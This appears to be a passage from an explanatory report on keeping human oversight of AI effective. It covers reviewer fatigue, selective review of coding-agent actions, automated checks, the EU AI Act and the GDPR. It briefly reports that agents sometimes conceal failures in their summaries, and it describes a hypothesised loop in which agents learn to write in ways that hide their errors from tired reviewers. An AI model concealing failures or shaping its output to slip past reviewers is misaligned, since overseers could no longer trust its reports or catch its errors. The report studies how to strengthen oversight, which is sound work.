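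Feedback on missed errors should help people who think the system is better than it is, but feedback after every case can make people less alert if errors are rare. A monthly summary may work better if it shows each reviewer both the errors they approved and the correct recommendations they rejected. Showing only the errors could encourage them to reject too many recommendations.

People sometimes approve a dangerous command by mistake and notice a moment later, so a company could delay such commands for a few seconds after approval and offer a cancel button. This wouldn't help someone who never read the command.

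Regular work without AI might preserve the skill people need to check its output, although the skill-loss studies don't show how much practice is enough. Suppose a clerk checks 1,000 cases a month, 2% of them contain an error, and each missed error costs $200. If practice keeps her catch rate at 60% instead of letting it fall to 45%, she catches three more of the 20 errors each month, which saves $600. If each practice case costs $10 in extra time, up to 60 a month would be worthwhile.

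Practice without the AI should include feedback on the correct answers, because it could otherwise reinforce errors people learned from the AI. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after they lost access to it. Rotating people between tasks, or between work with and without AI, might preserve skill and relieve boredom, but this is mostly an inference from research on fatigue and practice.

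### Asking less often

People have limited attention, so they may catch more errors if they review fewer decisions. In workshops run by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to review an AI's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check them all and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as focusing on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

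Suppose a coding agent takes 200 actions, ten of them dangerous. A developer can review all 200 and catch 5% of the dangerous ones, or review a selection of 20 and catch 17% of the dangerous ones in that selection. The 5% rate comes from late in a session in Anthropic's tester study, and the 17% rate from early in a session. The table shows how many dangerous actions she stops on average.

| Dangerous actions among the 20 selected | Stopped by reviewing 20 | Stopped by reviewing 200 |
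|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.5 |

Reviewing only the smaller set stops more dangerous actions than reviewing everything if the set contains more than 0.05 / 0.17 = 29% of them. If the selection is no better than random, the set contains on average only one of the ten dangerous actions, and reviewing everything stops about three times as many.

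This calculation slightly favours the smaller set, because the developer would be fresher at the start of the 200 prompts. If her catch rate fell steadily from 17% to 5% over the first 50 prompts and then stayed there, it would average 6.5% across all 200. The smaller set would then need to contain at least 38% of the dangerous actions.

The two catch rates also come from different people, so showing one developer fewer prompts might not raise her rate from 5% to 17%. If her rate stayed at 5%, reviewing fewer actions would save time but could not stop more errors. If the extra time for each action raised her rate to 50%, reviewing a random tenth of the actions would stop as many errors, on average, as reviewing all of them at 5%.

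The size of the possible loss matters as well as the number of errors. Suppose one of the ten errors would cost $100,000 and each of the others $1,000. If the smaller set includes only the $100,000 error, reviewing that set prevents an average loss of 0.17 × $100,000 = $17,000. Reviewing all 200 actions prevents an average loss of 0.05 × $109,000 = $5,450. Selecting actions by possible damage can therefore prevent more loss than reviewing everything, even if the selection misses most of the errors.

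### Replacing routine approval with automated checks

The case for automated checks is strongest when people catch very little. In Anthropic's study, the automatic check blocked 89% of the planted dangerous commands, while the testers stopped 13.6%. Out of 1,000 such commands, the check would let 110 through. If people also reviewed every command and caught 13.6% of those 110, they would stop about 15 more. That is a small gain for interrupting people at every command, unless the commands the check misses are especially harmful.

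These figures cover only plainly dangerous commands. A command can also look harmless but be wrong for a particular project, and software may have too little information about the user's aims to detect this. People can help more with such commands, which fits the finding that they reject plans far more often than single actions. Software could check the commands while the developer reviews the plan and a few irreversible steps.

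The main objection, which Mitchell and colleagues raise, is that people who stop approving actions lose situation awareness, so they no longer understand what the system is doing or what state it is in. If software then passes them a difficult case, they may not know enough to decide it. However, someone who clicks through 200 prompts without reading them may not know much more.

As a compromise, the agent can finish a logical unit of work and then show all the related changes together. The reviewer sees how the changes fit together and is interrupted less often, but this only suits actions that can wait or that she can undo. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw record of its actions, because agents sometimes conceal failures.

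People can also supervise a system without approving its individual decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which a person corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system or the work. Systemic oversight could reveal that a hospital's AI has become less accurate for one group of patients, but usually too late to help the first patients affected.

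### The proposals of Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, the position paper by Mitchell and colleagues, combines many of these remedies and divides them between the developers of AI agents and the organisations that use them. The evidence for the remedies varies a great deal.

| Proposal | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Make people think before approving | Judging first, questions about assumptions, a choice between options | Several trials with mixed results |
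| Use attention selectively | Limits on what an agent may do alone, batch reviews, automated checks | Anthropic's test supports automated checks; the case for batches is mostly reasoning |
| Monitor the reviewers | Review times, override rates, planted errors, audits | Airports have long experience with planted errors; the other signs need testing against missed errors |
| Train people | Unaided practice, evaluating AI output, recognising fatigue | A small trial supports training with failures; bias training has mixed results |
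| Change schedules | Breaks, rotation, shared shifts | Breaks helped in radar-watching experiments; rotation between AI-assisted and unaided work is a proposal |
| Change roles | Expert reviewers, no personal gain from approval, no output targets | Plausible from research on incentives, but not a tested package |

Unlike most of the other remedies, breaks and role changes don't depend on a tired person noticing that they are tired. If a reviewer misses a planted error, that can also trigger a break or retraining.

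One new proposal is to monitor whether an agent's messages become more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. Developers often train AI models on people's approvals, so if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward an agent for writing that way, which would make its errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a risk but have not shown that it occurs.

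People may adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. One counterargument is that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and its abilities may change faster than people can adapt. This is a reason not to rely on adaptation alone. But permanent restrictions could outlast the problem, so an organisation could review each restriction whenever the system changes.

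### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems. A provider develops a system or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it. High-risk uses include selecting job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. A coding agent for ordinary software work generally doesn't count as high-risk.

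Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. This awareness is a modest requirement because a reviewer can know about the bias and still approve errors.

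Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions, and to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An employer that gave reviewers 15 seconds per case might struggle to show that it had supported them. Six months of logs may not reveal a slow decline, so a deployer that wants to detect drift should keep suitable records for longer.

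Most of these duties do not yet apply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Neither article requires a deployer to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, plant errors to test them, or limit how often people may accept advice. Article 72 requires providers to collect data on a system's performance after sale and evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. This could justify measuring oversight in practice, but the article doesn't prescribe a test. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, note that the Act gives providers limited operational guidance. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight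 by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which is a stricter standard than having a trained person in place. EU aviation rules already come closer to that standard by requiring extra training for baggage screeners who score too low on projected threats.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide on the loan.

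An organisation can't assume that a score falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR just because a person signs off the decision. Decisions covered by Article 22 are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. Where the basis is a contract or consent, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision.

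The ruling set no acceptance rate above which reliance counts as strong. A bank could estimate how much its staff are influenced by the score by withholding the score in a random sample of cases, though neither the ruling nor Article 22 explicitly requires this.
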